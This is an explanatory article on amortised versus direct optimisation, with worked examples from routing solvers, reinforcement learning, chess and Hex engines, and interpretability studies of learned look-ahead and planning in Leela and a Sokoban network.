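# Amortised and direct optimisation in learned policies and run-time search

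## What is the difference between amortised and direct optimisation?

Amortised optimisation and direct optimisation are two ways for a system to reach a good answer. A direct optimiser generates candidate answers for each new case, scores them and returns the best. An amortised optimiser is a function trained beforehand on many cases that already have a solution or a score, and it maps a new case straight to an answer without comparing candidates. The term comes from accounting, where to amortise a cost is to spread it over time. Here, the computation used in training is spread over every later use of the function. Statisticians drew the distinction first. Researchers in AI safety adopted it because most of modern machine learning, including language models, is mainly amortised, while much of the older worry about dangerous AI concerned machines that search.

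### One routing problem, two methods

Suppose a van leaves a depot, calls at ten addresses and returns. The stops can be ordered in 10 × 9 × 8 × … × 1 = 3,628,800 ways, and a computer can measure every route and keep the shortest. This method needs only a map and a way to measure distance, and it always finds the shortest route. But twenty stops allow about 2.4 billion billion orders, so serious solvers avoid listing them all. *Understanding Human-like Solutions in Combinatorial Optimization via Learning and Search* (Yan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses one of these, the exact solver Concorde, as its standard. Concorde narrows the space of possible routes step by step until it can certify the optimum, and it has handled maps of up to 85,900 cities. This is still direct optimisation, because Concorde starts from scratch on each new map.

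The alternative is to train a neural network on a whole class of maps. The network in *Attention, Learn to Solve Routing Problems!* (Kool, van Hoof and Welling, 2018) takes in the coordinates of the stops and outputs the probability of going to each unvisited stop next. Repeatedly picking the most probable stop yields a complete route. During training, Kool and colleagues sampled routes on random maps, compared each with the route that the best earlier version of the network produced, and adjusted the weights to make the shorter ones more probable. On maps of up to 100 stops, the results were close to optimal. The method is amortised because the network reuses what it learned in training on each new map. Neural networks for routing problems go back to 1985, but Kool and colleagues point out that most of the early ones worked out each solution from scratch.

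Whether training is worthwhile depends on how many maps need routes. Suppose training takes 1,000,000 units of computation, a search takes 1,001, and a forward pass (one run of an input through the network's fixed number of layers) takes 1. Assume for simplicity that one forward pass produces a whole route. After *n* maps, searching has taken 1,001*n* units and the network has taken 1,000,000 + *n*, so the totals are equal at *n* = 1,000. A firm with a hundred maps should search, because that takes 100,100 units rather than 1,000,100. With a million maps, the network takes 2 units per map, including training, while search takes 1,001. In general, the break-even number of queries is the computation used in training divided by the computation saved per query.

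This arithmetic can overstate the advantage of learning. If the answers for the training examples come from a search that takes 1,001 units each, a thousand examples already use up the budget, and a thousand is very few. In *Efficient Decoder Scaling Strategy for Neural Routing Solvers*, Luo, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained their networks on about 61 million examples, running 60,000 steps on batches of 1,024 maps and using each map once. Kool and colleagues avoided the need for searched answers by training on scores, since measuring a route takes far less computation than finding the best one. The arithmetic also assumes that both methods return equally good routes, and usually they don't.

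The savings from amortisation vary a lot. In a statistical example from Amos's *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (2022), a trained network handles a batch of 1,024 problems in 0.4 milliseconds, while solving them from scratch to the same quality takes 8 seconds. The ratio is smaller for language models. *Amortized Latent Steering* (2025) estimates that methods that run an optimisation for every query use 10 to 100 times as much computation as ordinary text generation.

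### The two definitions

Write *x* for the case (the map), *y* for a candidate answer (a route), *A* for the set of answers within the system's reach, and *L*(*y*) for the loss of an answer on this case, where lower is better. A direct optimiser computes

$$g(x) = \arg\min_{y \in A} L(y)$$

which is to say that it returns the *y* with the smallest loss. The set *A* depends on the budget. With more computation the search covers more candidates, and the answer can only stay the same or improve by the measure of *L*.

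An amortised optimiser computes

$$g(x) = f_{\hat\varphi}(x), \qquad \hat\varphi = \arg\min_{\varphi} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\,L(y, f_\varphi(x))\,]$$

Here φ stands for the weights of a network *f*, *D* for a dataset of cases with their answers, and 𝔼 for the average over that dataset. Amortised optimisation still minimises a loss, but over weights instead of answers, and it finishes before the present case arrives. The loss now measures the mismatch between the network's output and a stored solution, instead of scoring a candidate route.

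Training on scores minimises the average loss of the network's own answers, without using stored solutions. Amos calls this objective-based training, and calls training on stored solutions regression-based. Regression works poorly when a case has several good answers. If half the training examples steer left around an obstacle and half steer right, the output with the smallest average squared error steers straight into it. Objective-based training doesn't have that problem, but it can get stuck in a local optimum, an answer that no small change improves.

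The plain formulas above come from a reader's comment on *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, a 2022 post by Beren Millidge, published by the AI safety company Conjecture, that set out the distinction for an AI safety audience. The mathematics in the post is confusing. Its formula for the direct case compares a probability distribution over parameters with a joint distribution over parameters and data, which are different kinds of object. In its formula for the amortised case, the search is over one set of parameters, but the result is given the name of another. Other readers noticed a maximum that should have been a minimum. The commenter who proposed the plain version also asked why a definition of computing the best response on the spot should involve statistical inference.

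### Where the idea comes from

The idea of amortised optimisation started in statistical inference. A statistician observes some data and wants the posterior, meaning the probability distribution over hidden causes given those data. The posterior is usually too hard to calculate exactly. Variational inference instead takes a simple family of distributions, such as bell curves, and adjusts the centre and width until the curve matches the posterior as closely as the family allows. Practitioners used to repeat this adjustment for every data point. The variational autoencoder, which Kingma and Welling introduced in 2013, replaced it with an encoder, a network that takes in a data point and directly outputs the centre and width. Amos traces the term "amortised" to this line of work.

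Cognitive scientists took up the idea almost immediately. Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, observed that standard inference algorithms are memoryless, so answering the same question twice takes twice as much computation. They suspected that people keep partial results. They told 146 participants about an army in which an officer defects with probability 0.7 if the officer's superior has defected and 0.3 otherwise, then asked them to judge who had defected. Half the participants answered a small question before a larger one that contained it, and the other half answered it afterwards. In the first group, a person's answer to the small question helped to predict their answer to the larger one, with a correlation of 0.28. In the second group the correlation was −0.11, which was not significantly different from zero. In a second experiment, people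 replied faster when the small question came first. The effect is modest, and storing and recombining earlier answers is a looser sort of reuse than fitting one function to a whole dataset, but both save computation.

Millidge came to AI safety from a statistical background. In *Reinforcement Learning as Iterative and Amortised Inference*, Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020) had already used the distinction to classify reinforcement learning algorithms, calling direct optimisation "iterative". The 2022 post applied it to an ongoing debate about whether trained systems pursue reward when they run or only repeat what earned reward in training. Millidge argued that the answer matters for safety because the two kinds of optimiser probably fail in different ways.

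### The amortisation gap

Because one function has to serve every case, its answer to a particular case may be worse than the answer found by optimising for that case alone. This shortfall is called the amortisation gap. For the van, it is the length of the network's route minus the length of the shortest route.

Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, measured it where the term originated. An encoder's bell curve can miss the posterior for either of two reasons: no curve in the family fits, or the encoder picked the wrong curve. Write *B*(*q*) for the score of a curve *q*, which is a lower bound on log *p*(*x*), the log-probability of the data under the model. Write *q*\* for the best curve in the family for this data point. Then

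$$\log p(x) - B(q) = \underbrace{[\log p(x) - B(q^*)]}_{\text{approximation gap}} + \underbrace{[B(q^*) - B(q)]}_{\text{amortisation gap}}$$

To find *q*\*, they optimised the curve separately for each image, without the encoder, until the score stopped improving. They report the gaps in nats, a natural-logarithm unit in which one nat corresponds to a factor of about 2.7 in probability. Amortisation accounted for 1.34 of the total shortfall of 2.77 nats on handwritten digits, 4.22 of 7.28 on pictures of clothing, and 37.47 of 52.22 on a simplified set of colour photographs. Sharing one function therefore caused a larger proportion of the loss on harder data. Larger encoders reduced the amortisation gap to 1.11 nats on digits and 3.09 on clothing. The images came from the training set, so the gap isn't simply a failure to cope with new images.

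A learned rule can do much worse on unfamiliar problems. *Survey on Neural Routing Solvers* (2026) reports results for LEHD, a learned routing rule that picks one stop after another with no search. Its gap to the reference solutions was 4.85% on maps of under 1,000 stops, 20.13% on maps of 1,000 to 10,000, and 49.35% on the largest maps, of which it completed only 11 out of 50. The gap for a simple hand-written rule that inserts stops in random order rose from 10.60% to 16.37% over the same range. But the gap for another learned rule, SIL, stayed between about 9% and 11% throughout, so not all learned rules get much worse on large problems.

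Search does not always give the better answer. The gap is the difference between the network's answer and the true optimum, which real search procedures often miss too. Amos mentions that an amortised optimiser may do well where step-by-step optimisation of a single case does poorly, because the network carries information from all the other cases.

### Model-free and model-based reinforcement learning

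Reinforcement learning trains a system by making actions that led to high reward more probable. The result is usually a policy, a function from a situation to a probability distribution over actions. At run time, model-free methods choose each action using the policy or a learned estimate of how valuable each action is, and no longer use the reward. Model-based methods keep a model of what each action leads to. Before each action, they use this model to simulate sequences of actions, add up the predicted rewards, and choose an action based on the totals.

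To a first approximation, model-free methods are amortised and model-based methods are direct. In a doctoral thesis, *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021), Millidge judged that the two distinctions line up "rather cleanly (although not perfectly)". Millidge and colleagues wrote both objectives as maximising expected reward plus a bonus for randomness in the choice of action. Direct optimisation adjusts a plan for the current state, while amortised optimisation adjusts the weights of a network to maximise the same quantity averaged over a dataset of states.

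The fit is imperfect because a system can plan without searching. A network could output a whole sequence of actions in a single pass, although Millidge and colleagues had no established example of such an algorithm in 2020. Search can also produce a policy instead of a plan, as in iLQR, a family of control methods that computes a new policy for every state it encounters.

### A test from animal learning

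Outcome devaluation experiments in psychology can distinguish the two by observing behaviour. Hungry rats learn to press a lever and then enter a food magazine to collect a pellet. The experimenter then makes the pellet worthless to them, by feeding them beforehand or by pairing the food with illness. When the rats get the lever back, it no longer delivers pellets, so that they can't learn anything new about what pressing brings. A rat that looks ahead from lever to pellet should press less straight away, while one that acts on a stored value for pressing should carry on, because that value holds no record of which food it was based on.

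Rats use both amortised and direct optimisation, depending on how long they have trained. *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) reviews the evidence. After moderate training, rats press a lever less when the food it delivers is devalued. After extensive training, devaluation no longer reduces pressing unless the task offers two actions that lead to two different foods. Brain lesions can also change whether rats respond to devaluation. Extensively trained rats still respond to it if they lack normal dopamine input to the dorsolateral striatum, and moderately trained rats ignore it if part of their prefrontal cortex is damaged.

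Daw and colleagues explained the pattern by how accurate each method is. Looking ahead makes good use of scarce experience, but each step of the search adds error. A stored value takes a lot of experience to get right, after which recalling it takes little computation and gives a stable result. In their model, the brain relies on whichever estimate is less uncertain, and simulations of this rule reproduced the switch from search to habit.

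The same test works on machines if we change the score, keep the network and its input fixed, and see whether behaviour changes at once. If the van's owner now cares about fuel instead of distance, a solver that receives the new costs returns a new route on its next run. The trained network returns the old route until somebody retrains it. The input must stay fixed because a language model may well answer differently when its prompt states a new goal, but that is the same function applied to a different *x*. The test also doesn't show what happens inside the network. The Conjecture post raises the possibility that training might produce a network that runs a search in its own activations towards a goal fixed in its weights. Changing the outside score would not change that network's behaviour, just as it would not change a habit.

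### Language models, reward models and KL divergence

A language model is a policy in which the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word). One forward pass gives a probability for every possible next token. Pretraining adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, across a very large body of text. To generate an answer, a program draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the network again. This is amortised optimisation, with the next token as the stored solution. A program that always takes the most probable token is maximising over the model's own probabilities, without using any score for the finished answer.

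Developers can add such a score with a reward model. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a network is trained to predict which one they prefer. The trained network can then assign a number to any answer. This number is called a proxy reward, and it can differ from the true reward, which is the quality people want.

One reader of the Conjecture post pointed out that a reward model can be used for either kind of optimisation. Reinforcement learning from human feedback changes the weights until the model tends to write answers that the reward model rates highly, so it then needs to generate only one answer per prompt. Rejection sampling leaves the weights unchanged, generates many answers to each prompt and filters them by reward. Both methods aim for a high reward, but the first needs extra compute during training and the second needs it at every query.

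Both methods shift the distribution of answers away from that of the base policy, the model as it stood beforehand. Researchers measure the shift by the KL divergence. For a new distribution *P* and an old one *Q* it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_i P_i \ln \frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

Suppose the base policy answers some prompt politely half the time and curtly half the time, and training changes this to 90% and 10%. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats. No change would give 0, and a policy that was always polite would give ln 2, or 0.693. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.511, so the divergence isn't a distance in the everyday sense. In reinforcement learning, developers often subtract a multiple of the divergence from the reward to keep the policy near its starting point.

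### Hybrids

Many strong systems combine amortised and direct optimisation by having a learned policy propose candidates and a search choose among them. This addresses the main weakness of each, because the search no longer has to examine millions of hopeless options and may correct the policy's mistakes on a particular case. Amos distinguishes fully amortised models, which never use the objective after training, from semi-amortised models, which do. A semi-amortised model typically starts from a learned first guess and improves it over a few steps, each of which moves the answer in the direction that lowers the objective.

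Routes that people sketch by eye show how much it can help to select the best of many attempts. Yan and colleagues collected over 20 million hand-drawn routes from 1,107 participants, about 139 for each map. The average route was 6.2% longer than the optimum with ten cities and 11.0% longer with 24. But the shortest human route for each 24-city map was on average only 0.3% longer than the optimum. Each of those routes took less than a minute to draw, and selecting the shortest only required measuring their lengths.

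Yan and colleagues did the same with networks, drawing up to 100 routes from a trained policy and keeping the shortest. They scored the results by similarity to human routes. For a network trained on optimal routes, a single draw shared 48.7% of its road segments with a human route, and the shortest of 100 shared 57.8%, almost the same as Concorde's exact solutions (58.0%). A network trained by reinforcement learning alone scored higher with one draw (52.1%) but reached only 54.6% with 100. Yan and colleagues attribute this to reinforcement learning concentrating probability on a narrow set of routes, so that 100 draws produce few real alternatives. They also tried beam search, which extends several partial routes at once to find the full route with the highest probability under the network. This is a search, but it maximises the network's probability without measuring the route's length.

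In the game-playing program AlphaGo, as the Conjecture post describes, a learned policy gives the planner plausible moves to start from, and a learned function estimates a position's value so the planner doesn't have to play every line to the end. *Optimization-like Reasoning in LLMs over Expanding Search Spaces* (2026) combines a language model with search in a similar way. A search builds a tree of partial solutions to each problem, fine-tuning trains the model on the best complete paths in those trees, and the tuned model then generates proposals for the same search.

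## How far can a trained network replace search?

Board games are useful for measuring what search adds, because programs such as AlphaGo keep the learned network and the search separate. Researchers can switch off the search, let the network pick the moves, and see how many games it loses. In chess, the best networks reach the level of human masters without search, but adding search makes them several hundred rating points stronger.

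Those ratings are Elo points. A player rated *d* points above an opponent should score, on average,

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

points per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A lead of 100 points gives 0.64 and a lead of 400 gives 0.91. Only differences matter, so ratings from two separate pools of players aren't comparable.

### ChessBench

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how much of a chess engine's search a network can replace. The engine, Stockfish 16, was the strongest at the time and examines many sequences of future moves before it returns a score. The researchers took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and ran Stockfish for 50 milliseconds on every legal move in every position. The resulting dataset, ChessBench, holds 15.3 billion action values, each an estimate of the chance of winning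 after a particular move in a particular position. Running the evaluations one after another would take 8,864 days.

They then trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict these values. The largest had 270 million parameters. Each network takes a position and a move, and outputs a probability for each of 128 bins that divide the range from 0% to 100%. Memorising the data would not be enough, because almost every game soon reaches positions that are not in it. Of the 10,000 chess puzzles in the test, only 1.33% started from a position in the training set.

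Ruoss and colleagues compared playing strength in a tournament with 400 games between each pair of players. The players included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine built on the same design. Both have a policy network, which gives a probability for each move, and a value network, which estimates who is winning. Their full versions also used Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations and concentrates on the promising ones. They ran 400 simulations per move.

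| Player | Search at run time | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 9M parameters | one step | 2025 | 88.9% |
| Transformer, 136M | one step | 2259 | 94.5% |
| Transformer, 270M | one step | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, policy network | none | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value network | one step | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | tree | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy network | none | 2292 | 88.6% |
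| Leela, value network | one step | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela, 400 simulations | tree | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish 16, 50 ms per legal move | tree | 2711 | 99.8% |
| Stockfish 16, 1.5 s per position | tree | 2935 | 100.0% |

The cleanest comparisons are between versions of the same engine with and without search. Tree search adds 693 Elo points to AlphaZero's policy network and 566 to Leela's, so the full version should score about 98% against the policy network alone for AlphaZero and 96% for Leela. Comparisons across engines are rougher because, as Ruoss and colleagues warn, the players differ in how they were trained and in whether they receive the history of the game.

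The 270-million-parameter transformer finished 412 Elo points below the version of Stockfish that labelled its data, and should score about 9% in games against it. Growing the network from 9 to 136 million parameters added 234 Elo points, but doubling it to 270 million added only 40. Ruoss and colleagues say it is unclear whether more scaling would close the gap.

The break-even calculation for the delivery van also applies here. Stockfish needs about 1.5 seconds to evaluate all the legal moves in a typical position, so the 8,864 days it spent on labels would have been enough for about 510 million moves of ordinary play. The network, which plays less well than Stockfish, has to play that many moves before it saves any Stockfish time.

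### One step of search remains

The word "searchless", which is common in this literature, is slightly misleading for the DeepMind transformers. Their network scores one move at a time. To choose a move in position *s*, the program runs the network once for every legal move, about 30 times in a typical position, and plays

$$\hat a(s) = \arg\max_{a \in A(s)} \hat Q(s,a)$$

where *A*(*s*) is the set of legal moves and *Q̂* is the predicted chance of winning. This is direct optimisation with a very small set of candidates and a learned score. The comparison covers a single move, and the network's training has to account for everything that might happen afterwards.

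Behavioural cloning removes even the step of scoring the position that each move leads to. Ruoss and colleagues trained another version of the network to predict only Stockfish's preferred move in each position. One forward pass then gives a probability for every move, and the program plays the most probable one.

In a smaller experiment with 9-million-parameter networks, the action-value version solved 83.3% of puzzles and the cloned version 65.7%. Ruoss and colleagues suspected that the difference came mainly from extra training data rather than from comparing moves, because each position supplies about 30 examples for action values and only one for cloning. When they trained the versions on equal amounts of data, the results largely supported this.

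In the AlphaZero and Leela rows, the value network beats the policy network by 215 and 126 points respectively. A value network can choose a move only by scoring the positions that the legal moves lead to, so some of the advantage may come from this one-step comparison. Some may also come from the value network having learned its task better.

The network's play on Lichess also relied on a little of Stockfish's search. When Stockfish finds a forced checkmate, the dataset records a 100% chance of winning, whether the mate takes three moves or five, so the network's scores don't distinguish quick wins from slow ones. The network also has no record of its previous moves, so in winning positions it sometimes switched between plans and drew. To address this, Ruoss and colleagues had the program check with Stockfish when the network scored its five best moves all above 99%. If Stockfish's evaluation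 confirmed this, the program played whichever of the five Stockfish ranked highest.

### The 2895 rating

The best-known result from this work is the 270M transformer's rating of 2895 in blitz (fast) games against humans on Lichess, which Ruoss and colleagues describe as grandmaster level. The network earned 2299 against other programs on the same site, and they fixed the tournament scale to that figure. The 2895 rating therefore can't be meaningfully compared with the tournament ratings, and the network did not outplay its teacher.

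The paper offers three explanations for why the network's Lichess rating is about 600 points higher against humans than against programs. Humans tend to resign lost positions, so the network avoids playing endings it handles badly. Few people on Lichess play against programs, so the two rating pools may be poorly calibrated against each other. Programs may also exploit the network's occasional tactical mistakes more reliably than people do.

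Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, prefer the word "master" to "grandmaster" because nobody has tested such a network at the slow time controls that decide grandmaster titles. The only other recorded games against a human that they could find were five exhibition games. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that BT4, a newer Leela policy network, won all five against a player rated above 2100.

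### Stronger networks since 2024

Training a network to imitate search may be the wrong approach for a player that will not search. Leela's policy network learns to predict how often the tree search visited each move. Miłosz and colleagues point out that visit counts are a noisy guide to which move wins most often when the rest of the game is played without search. The training positions also come from games played with search, and a weaker player without search reaches different positions.

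Researchers took the strongest network that the Leela project had released and trained it further on games against itself, with no tree search and a reward for winning. After about 2,000 steps it solved 94.9% of 100,000 puzzles, up from 93.9%, and its playing strength stayed level or rose slightly. A version they trained on puzzles alone made the largest gains in tactics but lost roughly 260 Elo. Puzzle scores are therefore a poor proxy for playing strength. In the ChessBench table, too, the 270M transformer nearly matches AlphaZero with search on puzzles but trails it by 171 points in play.

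A good network without search can beat a weaker one with it. *CHSM8* (2026) compares several recent chess models, including ChessLFM, which can run its own search. Searching raised ChessLFM's rating from 1687 to 2001 and increased its time per move from 24 to 759 milliseconds. Two networks introduced in the same paper were rated about 50 to 70 points higher than ChessLFM with search, using one forward pass per move. The DeepMind transformers received ratings between 2403 and 2584 against Stockfish in the same comparison, with the 136M network ahead of the 270M one. These ratings, and even the order of the networks, differ from those in the 2024 tournament, which is another reason not to mix ratings from different scales.

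Search still adds a great deal when the network stays the same. The engine in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) is rated 1,658 when it plays straight from its policy and 3,251 when it runs 100,000 simulations per move, which takes under five seconds on a consumer graphics card. The gains shrink as the search grows, and the last tenfold increase added 137 points. A much smaller network, distilled from the first (trained to reproduce its outputs), reached 2,873 with 100,000 simulations. The full-sized network reached about 3,114 with 10,000, so ten times as many simulations did not make up for the weaker network.

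Better networks have so far been used more to improve engines that search than to replace them. In *Chessformer* (2026), Monroe, Eilender and colleagues redesigned Leela's network around the geometry of the board, which added over 100 Elo to the full engine and led to tournament victories over Stockfish. Stockfish and Leela, which both search, were rated 3652 and 3444 on the April 2026 rating list cited in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026).

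### The exchange rate between training and search

Training and search can both make a player stronger. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how much of one replaces a given amount of the other in the game Hex. Two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their two sides wins. Hex has simple rules, and its difficulty is easy to adjust by changing the board size.

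Jones trained about 200 networks by AlphaZero's method, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, and saved 2,800 copies of them as they improved. The networks ranged from a single layer with one neuron to eight layers of 1,024. To measure the trade-off between training and search, Jones took copies trained on the 9×9 board and varied the search from 1 to 512 nodes (positions examined). Training had used 64. At constant playing strength, each tenfold increase in training computation reduced the search computation needed by a factor of about fifteen.

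Suppose a network needs to search 150 nodes to reach a certain rating. A network of the same size with ten times the training would need to search about 10. Another tenfold increase in training would reduce the search to one node, which means playing from the network alone. This is the minimum, so further training can't reduce the search any more.

The result surprised Jones, who had expected the same improvement to take much less computation at run time than in training. Jones eventually explained it with the idea behind amortisation in general, that a search has to improve the answer for one position, while training has to improve it for all of them.

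This rate may not hold for other games or larger boards. It comes from one game on a small board, where the best networks already matched perfect play, which limited how much either kind of computation could improve results. Jones found that the computation needed for perfect play rises about sevenfold each time the board grows by one row and column. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) reports similarly regular gains from training computation in two other board games, Connect Four and Pentago, but those gains don't show how much run-time search the extra training could replace.

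Much of the training that replaces run-time search is itself search. AlphaZero's method runs a tree search for every move of every practice game, and the network learns from the results. In the Connect Four and Pentago experiments, generating these games took far more computation than updating the weights. ChessBench also depends on earlier search, since Stockfish produced all its labels.

Jones also found that, in the range where more computation still helped, a player with twice its opponent's computation won about two-thirds of the time. The same odds arise in a toy game where each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of computation and the highest number wins. Jones suggests that playing Hex might amount to drawing strategies from a pool and keeping the best, but acknowledges that the match may be a coincidence.

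### How to look for a search inside a network

A network that plays well in a single pass might be recognising patterns, or it might have learned to work through future moves in its activations, the numbers that its layers pass to one another. In the second case, part of the search has only moved from the surrounding program into the network. Researchers can't tell which is happening from playing strength, so they have examined what happens inside the networks.

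Whether a trained network is found to search depends on what counts as search. Look-ahead means only that information about a future move affects the choice of the present one. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) defines a plan as a sequence of future actions, and search as a process that generates several complete or partial plans, evaluates their predicted outcomes and selects the best. A general search over an explicit objective would also need a separate score that could be replaced, for example if a van's owner wanted to minimise fuel use instead of distance.

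Most of the evidence comes from two methods. One is probing, in which researchers train a small, simple model to predict something, such as the move after next, from the network's activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information. But the probe might be computing the answer itself, so researchers train the same probe on a network with random weights for comparison. Even an accurate probe does not show that the network uses the information.

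Activation patching tests whether a network uses the information at a particular location inside it. The researcher runs the network on a chess position and again on a slightly altered one in which the best move is different. They then repeat the first run, replacing the activations at one location with those from the altered position. If the probability of the original best move drops sharply, the network's answer depended on information at that location. Patching shows where important information is, but not what computation produced it.

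### Look-ahead in Leela

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, applied both methods to T82, the Leela policy network used in the ChessBench tournament, with no tree search. T82 is a transformer, although Ruoss and colleagues, who wrote before the details were public, describe it as convolutional. The network has 15 layers and keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so information about a move tends to be stored in the activations for the square where the piece lands.

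They started from 900,000 puzzles and kept 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network failed, because they considered these hard to solve by pattern recognition alone. In the tenth layer, patching the landing square of the third move (the player's next move after the opponent's reply) cut the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average. That would lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential unrelated square in each puzzle cut the log-odds by only 0.55 on average.

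Jenner and colleagues then traced how the information travels. Transformers move information between squares through attention heads, and one head in the twelfth layer often links the landing square of the third move to that of the first. When they set this one attention value to zero, out of about 1.5 million, the log-odds of the right move fell by over 1.5 in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A probe predicted the third move with 92% accuracy, against 15% for the same probe on a random network.

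This is good evidence for look-ahead on hard puzzles, but the selection of puzzles probably makes look-ahead seem more common than it is in ordinary play. Jenner and colleagues also followed only the best line in each puzzle and did not test whether the network compares one line with another.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) tested a network on 609 puzzles with two roughly equal solutions. Disrupting the third move of one line often made the network more likely to start the other, as expected if its choice depends on later moves in both lines. Cruz also found traces of the fifth move and, more weakly, the seventh. The mechanisms varied with the type of position, and one important attention head was much more active when a checkmate was near. Cruz concludes that these results are not enough to distinguish true planning from sophisticated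 pattern matching.

Even when look-ahead works, it does not always determine the network's move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move that Leela's network would choose if it stopped after each layer. The same filters gave them 23,601 puzzles that the network solved and 8,648 in which an intermediate layer had the right answer but the final output was wrong. Many of the lost solutions were sacrifices, and the network usually replaced them with a quiet move. All the signs of look-ahead were still present in the failed puzzles, and a probe could decode the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles.

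The cause seems to be a learned preference for safe play in the last layers. When Sandmann and colleagues shifted the activations to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had lost. The preference is usually sound. The full network plays at 2268 Elo, compared with 1670 when its moves are read from the second-to-last layer, so the last layer helps far more than it harms.

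The same work shows an amortisation gap that search could have reduced. In 97.0% of the lost puzzles, the network's own value output rated the position after the correct move above the position after the move it chose, so comparing the two would have corrected the mistake. Sandmann and colleagues also ran Leela's training search on these puzzles, and it put 93.1% of its visits on the right move. Training would therefore have rewarded the solution if such positions had come up, but most of them probably never did.

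### Planning in Sokoban

A network with 15 layers has at most 15 consecutive steps of computation for following a line of play. In ChessBench, for a fixed number of parameters, puzzle accuracy rose to 81.3% with 16 layers but was 79.5% with 32. A recurrent network can compute for more steps than it has layers, because it runs the same layers repeatedly and carries its activations forward. The strongest evidence of learned planning comes from recurrent networks.

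Some trained networks play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019 Guez and colleagues introduced a recurrent network for such tasks that runs three layers three times before each move. It learns by model-free reinforcement learning and has no built-in search. They found that it solved more levels when it had extra time to run before its first move, and argued that it must be planning. Taufeeque and colleagues trained their own copy in 2024, and six extra steps at the start raised its success rate by 4.7%.

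Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside the network. They trained probes to predict whether a box would later leave each square and in which direction, and did the same for the player's path. The predictions form connected routes from boxes to targets when drawn on the board. Over successive rounds of computation, the network extends several routes at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and sometimes replaces a blocked route with another. The plans became more accurate when the network ran for extra steps. During training, accurate plans appeared at about the same stage as the network began to benefit from extra time.

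Bush and colleagues tested whether the plans drive behaviour by building levels with a short route and a long one, then editing the activations to favour the long one. Editing the third layer made the player walk the long way in 98.8% of attempts and push a box the long way in 80.6%. Edits with random directions succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1% of attempts, respectively. This is stronger evidence than finding that a patch damages the answer, because the edits produced an alternative the researchers had chosen beforehand.

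It has been harder to settle whether the network searches, in the sense of comparing plans by their value. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues could predict box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. They also found that the player sometimes walks in circles before an irreversible push, and that its plan changes 60% faster while it does so. But they found no representation of how good each plan was, and extra time helped on different levels from those where a standard search algorithm has to examine more positions. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network improves one plan by rules of thumb rather than choosing among several.

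In a later study, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, an overlapping team (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) examined the network's weights and reached a different conclusion. They found groups of activations that each represent pushing a box in one direction from a given square. One set of weights extends a path square by square. When a path hits an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and erases it, which is a form of backtracking. Competing paths suppress each other until the stronger one wins. Wiping the memory of these path activations cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other activations. The team found the same kinds of mechanism in four more networks trained from different starting points.

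They call the strength of a path a learned value function, and the network a mesa-optimiser, an AI safety term for a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. The weights show candidates, a kind of score and a selection, which is enough for search under the 2024 definition. But the score is closely tied to Sokoban. Although the training reward subtracts 0.1 for every step, the path activations do not record length. Shorter routes tend to be selected because they connect a box to a target sooner. The network has no separate objective that could be swapped for another, so this falls short of a general search.

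The learned procedure also has trouble with larger boards. The network trained only on 10×10 boards, and its paths fade out over longer distances. Taufeeque and colleagues got it to solve a 40×40 level by multiplying the weights that extend paths by 1.4. A hand-written search would have needed more time on the larger board, but its rules would not have had to change.

### A language model that changes its answer

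Some experimental language models are recurrent too. They run the same layers many times before producing a word, instead of writing out intermediate steps. This is called latent reasoning. In *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, Cui and Ye (2026) studied one such model, Huginn, which has 3.5 billion parameters and a block of four layers that it can repeat any number of times. Huginn was trained with random numbers of repetitions, so its output layers can turn the hidden state into an answer after any repetition. This let Cui and Ye track the probability of each answer through 30 repetitions without training a probe.

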